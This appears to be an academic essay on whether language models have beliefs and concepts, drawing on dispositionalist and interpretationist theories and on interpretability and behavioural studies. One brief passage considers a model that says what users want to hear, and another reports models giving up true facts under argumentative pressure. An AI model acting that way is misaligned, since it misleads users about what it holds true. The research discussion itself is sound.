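The best-known recent version is Eric Schwitzgebel's. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he says that each belief has a dispositional stereotype, a cluster of dispositions people associate with it. Each disposition has the form "if condition C holds, she is likely to do or undergo S". For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge, to have certain experiences, such as surprise at finding no beer there, and to think certain thoughts, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Someone believes that P if she matches the stereotype for P closely enough and in the right respects, which depend partly on why people are asking. Central dispositions count for more than marginal ones, but none is necessary or sufficient.

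Internal states aren't part of this definition, so it can't require one to recur. Suppose one mechanism makes a person go to the fridge and an unrelated one makes her say "There's beer in the fridge". She matches the stereotype as well as someone who does both because of a single stored sentence.

The dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe is stingy with his beer, so he may tell a guest that he has none while still believing there is some in his fridge. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. He doubts that any rule could identify them all, but he notices that excused lapses tend to stay within a narrow range. Once the guest leaves, Joe again acts as if there is beer in his fridge. If he had denied having beer without any motive or misunderstanding, we would expect him to deviate in other ways too, perhaps by buying more on the way home.

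Sometimes a person matches only part of a stereotype, and no excuse explains the mismatch. *Against dispositionalism* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2017) collects several of Schwitzgebel's examples. A mother says her son doesn't smoke marijuana, but she feels suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes, and she is likely to tell her therapist she is worried. Another person reads an email saying a bridge will be closed, drives towards it, and remembers the email only as she approaches. A third person slowly loses the ability to recall and recognise a name over a lifetime.

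Schwitzgebel calls such cases "in-between believing". He thinks it is not quite right to say either that the mother believes her son is innocent or that she doesn't. Once we have described what she is disposed to do, think and feel, there is no further fact to discover. He takes such cases to favour his view over representationalism, since a representation seems to be either present or absent, while a pattern can be partly present.

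But knowing that someone is "in between" does little to help us predict what they will do next. The mother and the driver are both in between, but a reminder would be enough to make the driver turn round, whereas the mother might well reject one.

### Belief as the best interpretation

Interpretationism also defines belief without mentioning internal states. It holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. The best-known defenders of this view are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson.

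Dennett's intentional stance is a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, the system is a believer if this works reliably and gives us predictions we couldn't easily get otherwise. Davidson imagines an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She can't find out what his sentences mean without assuming something about his beliefs, or find out what he believes without assuming something about what his sentences mean, so she has to work out both together. She can do this only if she assumes that he is mostly consistent and mostly right.

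Interpretationists assign beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which show why. Roughly, someone believes that P if she is disposed to do what would get her what she wants, supposing that P and her other beliefs were true. She desires that P if she is disposed to do what would make P true, supposing that her beliefs were true. Each definition uses the other notion, so no single action reveals a belief by itself. If a child picks a yellow crayon to colour a banana and wants a realistic picture, her choice suggests that she believes bananas are yellow. If she wants to annoy her brother, who hates yellow, we can't tell from her choice what colour she thinks bananas are.

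On this view, an interpreter can use the same belief to explain what someone says on Monday and what she paints on Tuesday, even if no internal state recurs. The attribution is correct if it is part of the best overall interpretation. It does not matter how the brain or network produces the two actions, as long as they make sense together.

### Fragmentation

When an agent's actions don't fit together, an interpreter can attribute fragmented beliefs to it. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton and a nearby railway were roughly parallel, but also that one ran north–south and the other east–west, which can't all be true. In 1982 he explained that his beliefs had been broken into fragments, and that different fragments guided his actions in different situations. The belief about the street's direction belonged to one fragment, the belief about the railway's direction to another,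 and the belief that they were parallel to both.

Stalnaker had a further reason to accept fragments. He describes a state of belief by the set of possible situations it leaves open. Someone with only one such state would believe everything that follows from her beliefs, because whatever follows is true in all those situations. But everyone misses some of these consequences. A person with several states of belief, each governing different actions, can believe one premise in one state and another premise in a second, and never draw the conclusion.

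Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo turned this idea into a way of describing people in detail. Someone asked for an English word that ends in "mt" may be unable to think of one, but if asked whether "dreamt" is such a word, she will agree at once. It would be equally misleading to say that she has the information or that she lacks it. Elga and Rayo instead list the conditions under which she might draw on information, which they call elicitation conditions, and state what is available to her under each.

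We can do the same for the popular version of the banana story, in which one mechanism supplies the colour and another judges the sentence. This example assumes that the popular version is correct and that choosing a paint depends on the colour mechanism. The table shows what is normally available to the model and what would be available if someone disabled the colour mechanism.

| Elicitation condition | Available with both mechanisms | Available without the colour-supplying mechanism |
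|---|---|---|
| "What colour is a banana?" | Bananas are yellow | Nothing about their colour |
| Choosing a paint for a picture of a banana | Bananas are yellow | Nothing about their colour |
| "True or false: bananas are yellow" | Bananas are yellow | Bananas are yellow |
| "True or false: bananas are blue" | Bananas are yellow | Bananas are yellow |

All the entries in the middle column are the same, so "the model believes that bananas are yellow" summarises the column without losing information, even though two mechanisms are involved.

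The right-hand column is different. If we say that the damaged model believes that bananas are yellow, we will expect it to pick the right paint, but it will do so only by luck. If we say that it doesn't believe this, we will expect it to do no better than chance on the true-or-false questions, but it will get them right. The table also suggests that the model could get round the damage by listing the common colours and judging a sentence about each, which should lead it to yellow. The order of the questions should matter too, because a model that has just agreed that bananas are yellow has that sentence in its context when it chooses a paint, and may then choose correctly. Describing the model as believing, not believing or being in between would not lead us to expect any of this.

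A table like this is useful only if its rows are fairly general. If every new wording needed its own row, the table would record past answers but predict nothing. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that finding fragmented beliefs takes careful observation across contexts, and they find it hard to see how anyone could discover them with a probe. They seem right that a probe alone isn't enough. A probe trained on true-or-false sentences might classify "bananas are yellow" as true in the damaged model without showing that the model can't choose a paint.

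### Do dispositions explain anything?

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositionalists describe behaviour without explaining it. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. They argue that a disposition likewise can't produce an action without a mental event, such as the activation of a representation.

A dispositionalist could reply that the real causes are whatever underlies the dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this can't be a kind of brain state, because no brain area or type of neural activity corresponds to a given belief. If it is something psychological, the obvious candidates are mental representations, and the dispositionalist has then adopted the view she set out to reject. She can't avoid the problem by denying that beliefs are causes, because inference is a causal process in which believing that P, and that if P then Q, leads people to believe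 that Q.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support the objection with an old experiment on sorting cards. People told to make a pile of spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both instructions pick out the same cards. A representationalist can explain the difference by the extra negations in the second group's representation of the task. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but this repeats the finding. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that Elga and Rayo's kind of fragmentation also just restates the data. They agree that beliefs are fragmented, but they explain this by separate stores of representations in the mind.

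The dispositionalist's best reply is to accept that behaviour has internal causes but deny that they must correspond one-to-one with beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, raises what he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. In his example, Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer in the fridge door, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge, and a huge number of similar things. If each belief is a separate representation, there should be a fact about exactly which of them made her get up, but it is hard to believe that there is such a fact. Some mechanism certainly made her get up, and it may involve representations, but it needn't contain a separate item for each thing she believes.

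This reply seems good enough for the question of whether Cynthia has the belief, but the dispositionalist should admit that it doesn't explain the card experiment. On the other side, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum concede that traits such as conscientiousness help us predict and understand what people do, even though a trait isn't a separate part of the mechanism. Saying that Cynthia got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge could be an explanation of the same kind. It implies that she would have stayed on the couch if she had seen her roommate finish the last bottle.

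In a 2016 blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism*, Schwitzgebel wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science ever found the structure that a person has when she believes, say, that her daughter is at school.

Even if the objection succeeded completely, it would show at most that a belief needs some internal representation, not that it needs a single recurring one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum insist that representationalism has no commitments about how the mind stores beliefs. On their account, the same person may hold a belief in one store and its opposite in another, and different kinds of behaviour may draw on different stores.

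### Does this make belief too cheap?

If only behaviour matters, it may seem that almost anything could have beliefs. For example, everything a lectern does fits the claim that it believes it is in the best place in the world and wants to stay there.

Dennett himself uses the example of a lectern to limit what counts as a believer. Treating it as one gives us no new predictions, because we already knew that it would stay where it was. The intentional stance is much more useful for a chess computer, because hardly anyone could predict its moves from its circuits, while anyone who knows chess can predict that it will save its queen. Dennett accepts that some fairly simple systems have beliefs of a limited kind. Davidson set a much stricter limit. He held that a creature has beliefs only if it grasps that a belief can be mistaken, and that only creatures with a language can grasp this, so by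 his standard a dog has no beliefs.

Block's imaginary machine, which holds an hour's conversation by looking up its replies on a list, is a harder case for interpretationism than the lectern. An interpreter who knew only the conversation would predict the machine's replies very well by treating it as a believer. Dennett's limit excludes the machine only if the interpreter may look inside and see the list. An interpretationist can reply that nobody could build such a machine, which is true but doesn't answer the objection in principle. A better answer is that the best interpretation must also cover what the system would do if someone altered it or talked to it for longer, and in those cases the machine would stop behaving like a believer.

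Language models are not such machines. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some of their training text word for word but also produce new text, and that their capacity to memorise is limited. A model can still be right for the wrong reasons, for instance because similar questions occurred in its training data. Good answers are therefore only provisional evidence of an underlying ability, and an interpreter who has seen a model succeed on one familiar test doesn't yet know how far her interpretation holds.

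Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism is harder for an AI system to satisfy than interpretationism, because it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls versions of dispositionalism that include these dispositions wide and versions that leave them out narrow. A system with no experiences could have all the dispositions that a narrow version associates with a belief, but only some of those that a wide version does. The paper argues that almost all the theories of belief it considers suggest that language agents, which are systems built around a language model that can plan and act, can have beliefs. Schwitzgebel has been inclined to doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs, partly because it may not be consistent enough and partly because he doubts that it is conscious.

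### Should we say that language models have beliefs?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that systems like ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires and the rest of an ordinary mental life. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, they argue directly from what models can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, rather than checking models against a theory of belief. For desires, according to Friedman and Duede, they list typical features, such as acting to get what one wants and attending to information about it, and require a system to have enough of them. This resembles Schwitzgebel's stereotypes in that no single feature is essential.

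*Are language models rational?* (2024) describes a shorter argument. Many models can tell us that Paris is the capital of France, so people naturally say that the models know it, and knowing something entails believing it. The doubtful step in both arguments is the description of what the model does. A sceptic who thinks that models have no beliefs will also deny that they know things, or will say that they "answer" questions only as a calculator does. Cappelen and Dever can fairly ask her why the ordinary description should be false when it works so well, but they then need something like an interpretationist's view of why it matters that a description works.

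In a 2024 paper that openly relies on interpretationism, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. The text in a library has meaning only because people wrote it, and much of what a model produces could get its meaning from human authors in the same way. But a model can also invent a name for something new and use it to refer to that thing. No earlier author used the name, so it is hard to see where the reference comes from unless the model intended to refer. Interpretationists can say that it did, if beliefs, desires and intentions explain its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that very simple creatures could have attitudes in this sense, and that they make no claim about consciousness or intelligence. Their argument gives interpretationists a reason to attribute attitudes to models, but it will not persuade anyone who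 rejects interpretationism.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) thinks that the concept of belief is tied to behaviour. A bare model only assigns probabilities to the next token, and does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. As such systems become more sophisticated, he finds it increasingly appropriate to speak of belief without qualification.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. AI agents that write software make plans, test their code and try again when something fails, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and goals. But users set those goals, and each session starts with no record of earlier ones unless someone adds a memory. A slight change in the wording of a question can also change a model's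 behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing any one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires.

One suggested reply is that each session with a model produces a separate agent. On this view, the agent that wrote you a poem on Monday no longer exists, and the one that plays chess with you on Tuesday wants to win and has no interest in poetry. This account works better for goals than for beliefs about facts. If a million sessions all start out treating Paris as the capital of France, it would be odd not to mention that they have this in common, and their shared weights explain why they do.

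Their other reply is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. This could well be true, since people also tell others what they want to hear. But an interpreter could explain away any contradiction as a lie, so the reply needs support from correct predictions. If a model's answers change to please people, they should follow the user's opinions and stop changing when the user has none.

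### One number for sixteen answers

Researchers can measure whether a model's answers are coherent enough. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models cases in which something was unknown and asked about each case in 16 ways. They used three kinds of case, with 500 of each. In the first, the model read a patient's clinical details, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to find out who among them is secretly the werewolf. In the third, it had to predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet.

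Smolin and Wilder supposed that each model had, for each case, a degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1, and tried to predict all 16 answers from it. For a yes-or-no decision they used

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), α reflects how readily the model says yes to that prompt, and β reflects how strongly its answer depends on *z*. To take made-up values, if α is 1.39 and β is 2, a model with *z* = 0.6 says yes 90% of the time, and one with *z* = 1/3 says yes half the time.

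The formula has to be simple because, as they point out, a single number could encode any behaviour if the rule for getting from the number to the behaviour were complicated enough. Requiring the chance of a "yes" to rise or fall steadily with *z* keeps the attribution from being empty, much as Dennett's demand for new predictions does.

The researchers then worked out *z* from a model's probability estimates and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the estimates from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation. The predictions stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the formula to some phrasings of the decision, or some kinds of case, and tested it on others. Replacing *z* with two numbers didn't noticeably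 help. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

This is good evidence that, for the strongest models, a table of these 16 elicitation conditions would have nearly the same entry in every row. It doesn't show that a single internal state produced the answers, because an observer calculated *z* from the outside, and separate mechanisms that produced the same conclusion from the same evidence would fit the formula equally well. The experiment gave the model all the evidence afresh each time, so it tested whether the model judged one body of evidence consistently, not whether it could use a stored fact, like the colour of a banana, in every kind of task.

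Smolin and Wilder also let a model reason and then sampled several continuations from the same point. The degree of belief changed meaningfully as the reasoning progressed. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to a particular run of the model rather than to the model in general. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's idea of separate agents.

### Arguing a model out of its beliefs

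A model might judge consistently when unchallenged but still give up its view under pressure. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to make models abandon facts that much of our other knowledge depends on. They use "core beliefs" to mean commitments that people hold on to even when they can't answer an argument against them, because so much else they believe would have to change.

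They used five false statements: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. The models began by rejecting them, often in strong terms. The researchers then pressed them with four kinds of challenge:

- appeals to friendship and trust between the user and the model;
- arguments that the model has no real knowledge, only patterns from its training data;
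- attempts to turn its earlier concessions against it;
- criticism of the way it was arguing.

None of these offers evidence for a false statement such as "the Earth is flat". A model "capitulated" if it endorsed the statement or openly suspended judgement. Sokol and colleagues tested eight models in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, with five fresh conversations for each model and statement.

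All the models gave in at some point, the earlier ones usually within three to eight turns. Some of the later ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but gave in to arguments about whether they could know anything. They first conceded that their confidence only reflected their training data, and eventually withdrew the fact. According to the researchers, no model took the obvious option of keeping the belief while admitting that it couldn't answer the argument. They conclude that the tested facts didn't function as core beliefs under these conditions.

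The result is weaker than it may sound. One capitulation in five conversations was enough to count, and the paper doesn't report how often models capitulated. Suspending judgement counted as capitulation just as saying that the Earth is flat did, so by that standard a philosophy student who admitted she couldn't prove she had hands might also have capitulated. Sokol and colleagues didn't put people through the same conversations. They also didn't test minor facts, so they can't say whether models capitulate less often on important facts than on minor ones. They accept that a model may have been playing along, although they told the models not to and excluded openly hypothetical answers.

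Schwitzgebel's remark about excused lapses suggests how to find out. If a model that has just written "The Earth is flat" still plans a flight route on a globe, its lapse is as narrow as Joe's denial that he has beer, and it is natural to say that it believes the Earth is round. If it plans the route on a flat map, the change affects more than what it writes. One model went on to describe a flat world, with a sun circling overhead like a lamp, but people can do that in a story without believing it. It would also help to know whether the models went back to the truth later in the same conversation, but the paper says in one place that each conversation stopped at the first capitulation and in another that it continued for all 20 turns.

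### What instability counts against

Suppose that a model says the Earth is round in every new conversation and stops saying so only after a long argument about whether it can know anything. This is evidence against a belief that survives in every context, but hardly evidence that the model had no belief at the start, when it gave reasons for its view and rejected the alternative. The model's first answers and its later ones might belong to different fragments, as Lewis's beliefs about the street and the railway did, or the model might keep one belief throughout and stop expressing it. An interpreter can decide between these possibilities by looking at what else changes with the answer.

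A belief has to show itself in more than the one answer that led us to attribute it. Suppose a model's answer flips whenever someone rewords the question. We could say that it believes one thing when the question contains the word "fruit" and another when it doesn't. But if its answer to one wording doesn't help us predict what it will infer, choose or say next, we have no grounds for attributing even a belief restricted to that context. Batson's comparison with a book that favours pizza on one page and pasta on another seems apt for a model like this.

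Most models will probably fall between these extremes, at different points for different subjects. Both of Lewis's fragments contained the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, so he could rely on it whichever fragment he was using. Only his beliefs about direction depended on the occasion. A model could likewise have a belief about bananas that it uses in every task, a belief about the Earth that it loses under pressure, and no belief about a question where its answers follow no pattern.

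## Evidence on concepts: one shared representation or many parallel mechanisms

Whether a language model uses a single internal state for a concept is partly an empirical question. Some researchers have found one state that helps to produce many different answers about the same thing, while others have traced a single answer to several mechanisms running in parallel. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can represent something in one place and still have several ways of computing or using that representation.

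### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic's researchers described in 2024, was among the first clear examples of a concept-like state in a large commercial model. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers tested whether this one was specific. Beckmann and Queloz report that it reached its strongest activation only when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge.

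This is good evidence that one decoding rule can pick out the bridge in many contexts. The evidence that a single state causes what Claude says about the bridge is weaker. When the researchers amplified the feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude turned conversations on any topic back to the bridge, so the feature can cause talk about it. But the feature might contribute little at ordinary strength. The experiment also didn't test whether one state underlies Claude's separate answers about the bridge's colour, designer and city.

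There is also some doubt about what counts as one feature. Sparse autoencoders can split a feature into several, so the number of features found may depend partly on the autoencoder.

### Swapping France for China

An experiment that Anthropic published in July 2026 comes much closer to the right test. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model is ready to put into words. They measured how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

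*J* = average of ∂**y**/∂**x**

Here **x** is the activation vector at the layer under study and **y** is the vector at the final layer. Combining *J* with the model's own mapping from final activations to words gives one direction for each word in its vocabulary. Moving the activations along a word's direction makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output that word now or later. Averaging filters out effects specific to one text.

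The researchers then gave the model sentences to complete about France's capital, main language and continent. In each case they swapped the activations' positions along the directions for "France" and "China" and left everything else unchanged. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. We would expect this if one state for France feeds all three answers. The result also fills a gap in Budding's evidence about the Eiffel Tower, which concerned only the tower's location.

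The swap also works when the concept's name never appears in the prompt, so the directions do more than reflect the prompt's words. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, it answered "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer as predicted 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

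The swap worked less well for some concepts than for France. The researchers tried 16 kinds of question, four each about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap put the right new answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries did best and number words worst, and most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction. The model may handle small numbers by other means, or the directions for number words may not match how it represents numbers. The experiment therefore supports a single cause for some concepts, but leaves open whether the others have one that the method missed.

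The part that recurs is also small. When the researchers split the model's activation pattern for a concept into a part made up of these directions and a remainder, the first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. Yet in an experiment where the model had to think of an item and then name it, swapping that part put the new item in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5%. Someone who compared whole activation patterns to decide whether a state had recurred would mostly be comparing the remainder, which has little effect on what the model reports.

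### When a state is present but not used

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage that never named the language, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" while the model read a question about it. Asked what language the passage was in, the model said French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It also still noticed the change of language when they inserted a French sentence into the passage.

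The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to read from the activations in all these tasks, so a single decoding rule works for all of them. An evaluator who relied on decoding alone would wrongly conclude that one state also played the same causal role in every task, when a single cause operates in only some of them.

The researchers found a sharper split in how models track line length. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no number appeared along the directions for number words, and swapping those directions made no difference. When it had to say how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear there, and a swap from the forties to the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give only the number's first letter, the swap changed "F" to "S".

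This looks quite like the imaginary speaker with two states for every word. But the two ways of using a line's length aren't completely separate, because the model can put the information into reportable form when a question requires it. Influence in the other direction is harder to find, since changing the reportable state did not change where the model broke its lines, just as changing "Spanish" to "French" did not change the language it wrote in. Because the model did each task in a separate run, the experiments don't show whether it would detect the conflict if it labeled a passage French and then continued it in Spanish.

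The researchers compare the set of directions to the global workspace of neuroscientific theory, a shared space where the brain posts selected information for many specialised processes to read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) take up the question of consciousness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, but we can ask about concepts without settling it. The comparison suggests a hub that connects some of a concept's subskills and not others. Consistent with this, when the researchers suppressed the workspace, the model could still speak fluently and do much of its routine processing, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out.

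### Adding 36 and 59

The opposite picture, of separate mechanisms working together, comes from arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it doesn't add the ones, carry and then add the tens, as children learn to do. In an example that Beckmann and Queloz take from research published by Anthropic in 2025, it uses several routes at once:

- One estimates the rough size of the sum, at about 92.
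- Another works out that the sum ends in 5, as any number ending in 6 plus any number ending in 9 must.
- A third works out that the last two digits are 95.

The rough estimate, 92, is wrong, and the last digit alone leaves 5, 15, 25 and so on. Together they are enough, because 95 is the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The last two digits leave 95 and 195, and the estimate rules out 195. Each route raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 gets the highest score.

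If the model had only the estimate and the last digit, the estimate could be off by almost 5 and the model would still answer correctly, but an estimate of 88 would lead it to answer 85. The routes are coordinated in that they contribute to one result and make up for one another's imprecision. But they don't correct one another in the stronger sense that earlier seemed to make several subskills one skill. If the estimate were badly off, the other routes could outweigh it, but adding up the scores wouldn't make the model estimate again.

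No single component produces the answer, so the answers to different sums have no single common cause. However, the model reuses the individual routes, which are stored in its weights, for many sums. For example, the route that produces the final 5 here could also produce it for 16 + 29.

This kind of multiplicity seems to me much weaker evidence against having a concept than the kind in the popular banana story, because all three routes contribute to the same answer. A child who adds on paper also has one step for the ones and another for the tens, and nobody suggests that she has two concepts of addition. If a model used all three routes whenever it added, whether the sum appeared in digits, in words or in a story about shopping, one could reasonably treat them as a single mechanism with three parts. A model that used these routes for digits and unrelated ones for stories would be a harder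 case, but the example doesn't bear on it because it covers only one sum in one format.

### One board, many rules

Othello-GPT provides evidence of both kinds within one small model. The version that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained in 2023 predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. When they retrained it with a quarter of all possible lines of play missing, it still reached 99.98% on a test that included those lines. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes this as strong evidence that the model was not just looking up memorised moves.

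Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read the board inside the model in terms of "mine" and "yours". When they changed one disc on this internal board from "yours" to "mine" without altering the transcript, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. So the internal board meets two of the four standards of recurrence. One fixed set of probes reads it across positions, and altering it changes the predicted moves as expected from its supposed content.

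Lin and colleagues (2024) then studied how the model works out the board. It appears to rely on many narrow rules rather than the one general rule a person would use, which is that discs change colour when they are caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. For example, one rule updates certain squares only when somebody plays A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Other components detect arrangements in which a given move is legal, and others track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common late on, such as those at the edge.

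The later study and the earlier ones concern different stages of the process, so the later one doesn't refute the others. Many rules contribute to the board representation, which then contributes to the moves. The common cause requirement concerns what a state helps to produce, so the representation can still meet it when many different rules contribute to that representation. The representation also coordinates the rules, since a later step can combine their results without each rule having to interact with every other.

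Nanda and colleagues found, however, that the model relied less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, and the model often selects a move before it has finished computing the board. As with the Spanish passage, a state can be readable even when the model is not using it.

Yuan and Søgaard found in 2025 that larger and more recent models trained on Othello formed very similar internal boards, which suggests that the original finding was not an accident of one small model. Beckmann and Queloz still caution against concluding too much from a game with 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information.

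### What stays the same when the format changes

Contexts often differ in format. A teacher can test whether a pupil understands opposites by asking her for the opposite of "big" or by giving her four words to choose from, and will take a right answer in either format as a sign of the same understanding. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) investigated whether a model's internal state is also the same in both formats.

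They started from function vectors, which other researchers described in 2023 and 2024. If a prompt contains a few pairs such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", certain attention heads carry information about the task. Researchers can add up those heads' outputs to get a single vector, which they can insert elsewhere. Given only the word "fast" and the vector for opposites, a model tends to answer "slow". This looks very much like a single state for the concept of an opposite.

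Opiełka and colleagues set a demanding standard for such a state. If *f*(*x*) is the model's internal representation of a prompt *x*, then

*f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

should hold for every change *t* that leaves the concept alone, such as a change of language or format. They tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, on opposites and on categories ("table, furniture").

The function vectors for opposites did not stay the same across question formats. The English and French vectors resembled each other when the questions were open-ended, but the multiple-choice vector for opposites resembled the multiple-choice vector for categories more than it resembled the open-ended vector for opposites. It evidently carried much information about the kind of answer the model had to give. The most important heads were more stable. When the researchers included the other formats in their search,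 89 of the top 100 heads remained the same. But the same heads are used for many different tasks, so their recurrence is not evidence of a state for opposites in particular, just as a speaker's general procedure for searching a list is not evidence of a concept of John.

The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a concept. They summed the outputs of the best three to get what they call a concept vector. On a scale where 1 means identical, the vectors for one concept had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The concept's representation therefore recurs in the sense that its activation patterns are similar, though not identical.

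To test whether the model used these vectors, the researchers gave it examples that mixed opposites with translations into French, leaving it unclear which it should produce. Adding a concept vector for opposites made an opposite more likely. A vector from French prompts worked as well as one from English prompts, but one from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. One vector could therefore replace another at an average similarity of 0.8 but not at 0.7. The similarity scores alone could not have shown this, which is a good reason to test by intervention whether patterns that seem the same really are.

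With no examples in the prompt, function vectors produced the right answer 58% of the time in the larger model, and concept vectors 2%. The function vectors, which varied with the format, did more to produce an answer by themselves than the more constant concept vectors. A natural explanation is that one part of the model identifies the relation and another turns it into the required kind of answer. The concept vector was sometimes right when the model's answer was wrong, so the two parts are only loosely coordinated.

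The researchers found no constant vector for "previous" or "next". The larger model correctly answered 98% of questions about the items before and after a given day, month, letter or number, but it represented these questions differently from questions about which item stood next to a marker in a row. It also generalised poorly. Its accuracy on puzzles that depend on the order of the alphabet fell from 35% with the normal order to zero when the researchers moved ten or more letters.

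This is some of the best evidence that a missing common state matters, since the model also lacked the general skill. But the puzzles were hard for the model even with the normal alphabet, and the method could detect only states encoded as a direction. The comparison also covers only a few concepts in two models from 2024, so it doesn't show whether current models have the same weakness.

### Three levels of understanding and a "motley mix"

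Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it has a concept. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it has factual knowledge, which includes keeping track of a changing situation, as Othello-GPT does. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and uses a rule that connects them.

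Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers "modulo 113", which means starting again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12. So 55 + 71 comes to 126 − 113 = 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right as well. It had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle and to add them by rotation. To add *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* roughly as follows:

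score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

It does this for five values of *k*, each of which sets a different speed around the circle. For 55 + 71, the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at all five speeds only when *c* is 13. Other answers give a high cosine at some speeds and a low one at others.

The network here has replaced a table of sums with one principle, though it carries out that principle through five parallel calculations. All five apply the same formula to every sum, unlike five shortcuts that each work for only some sums. The number of mechanisms therefore doesn't determine whether a system has grasped a rule.

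Beckmann and Queloz think that in large language models such principled mechanisms operate alongside memorised answers and superficial shortcuts, in what they call a "motley mix". Training puts little limit on how many mechanisms a model acquires, so it tends to acquire several for each task and run them in parallel. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make every sport more likely, while the name separately makes basketball more likely and other sports less so.

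One of the studies they cite, by Merullo and colleagues in 2025, suggests that the mixture extends to the weights. When the researchers removed components that each mattered for only a few inputs, the model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text in the prompt. So the model may use different weights to recall a fact than to look it up in the prompt.

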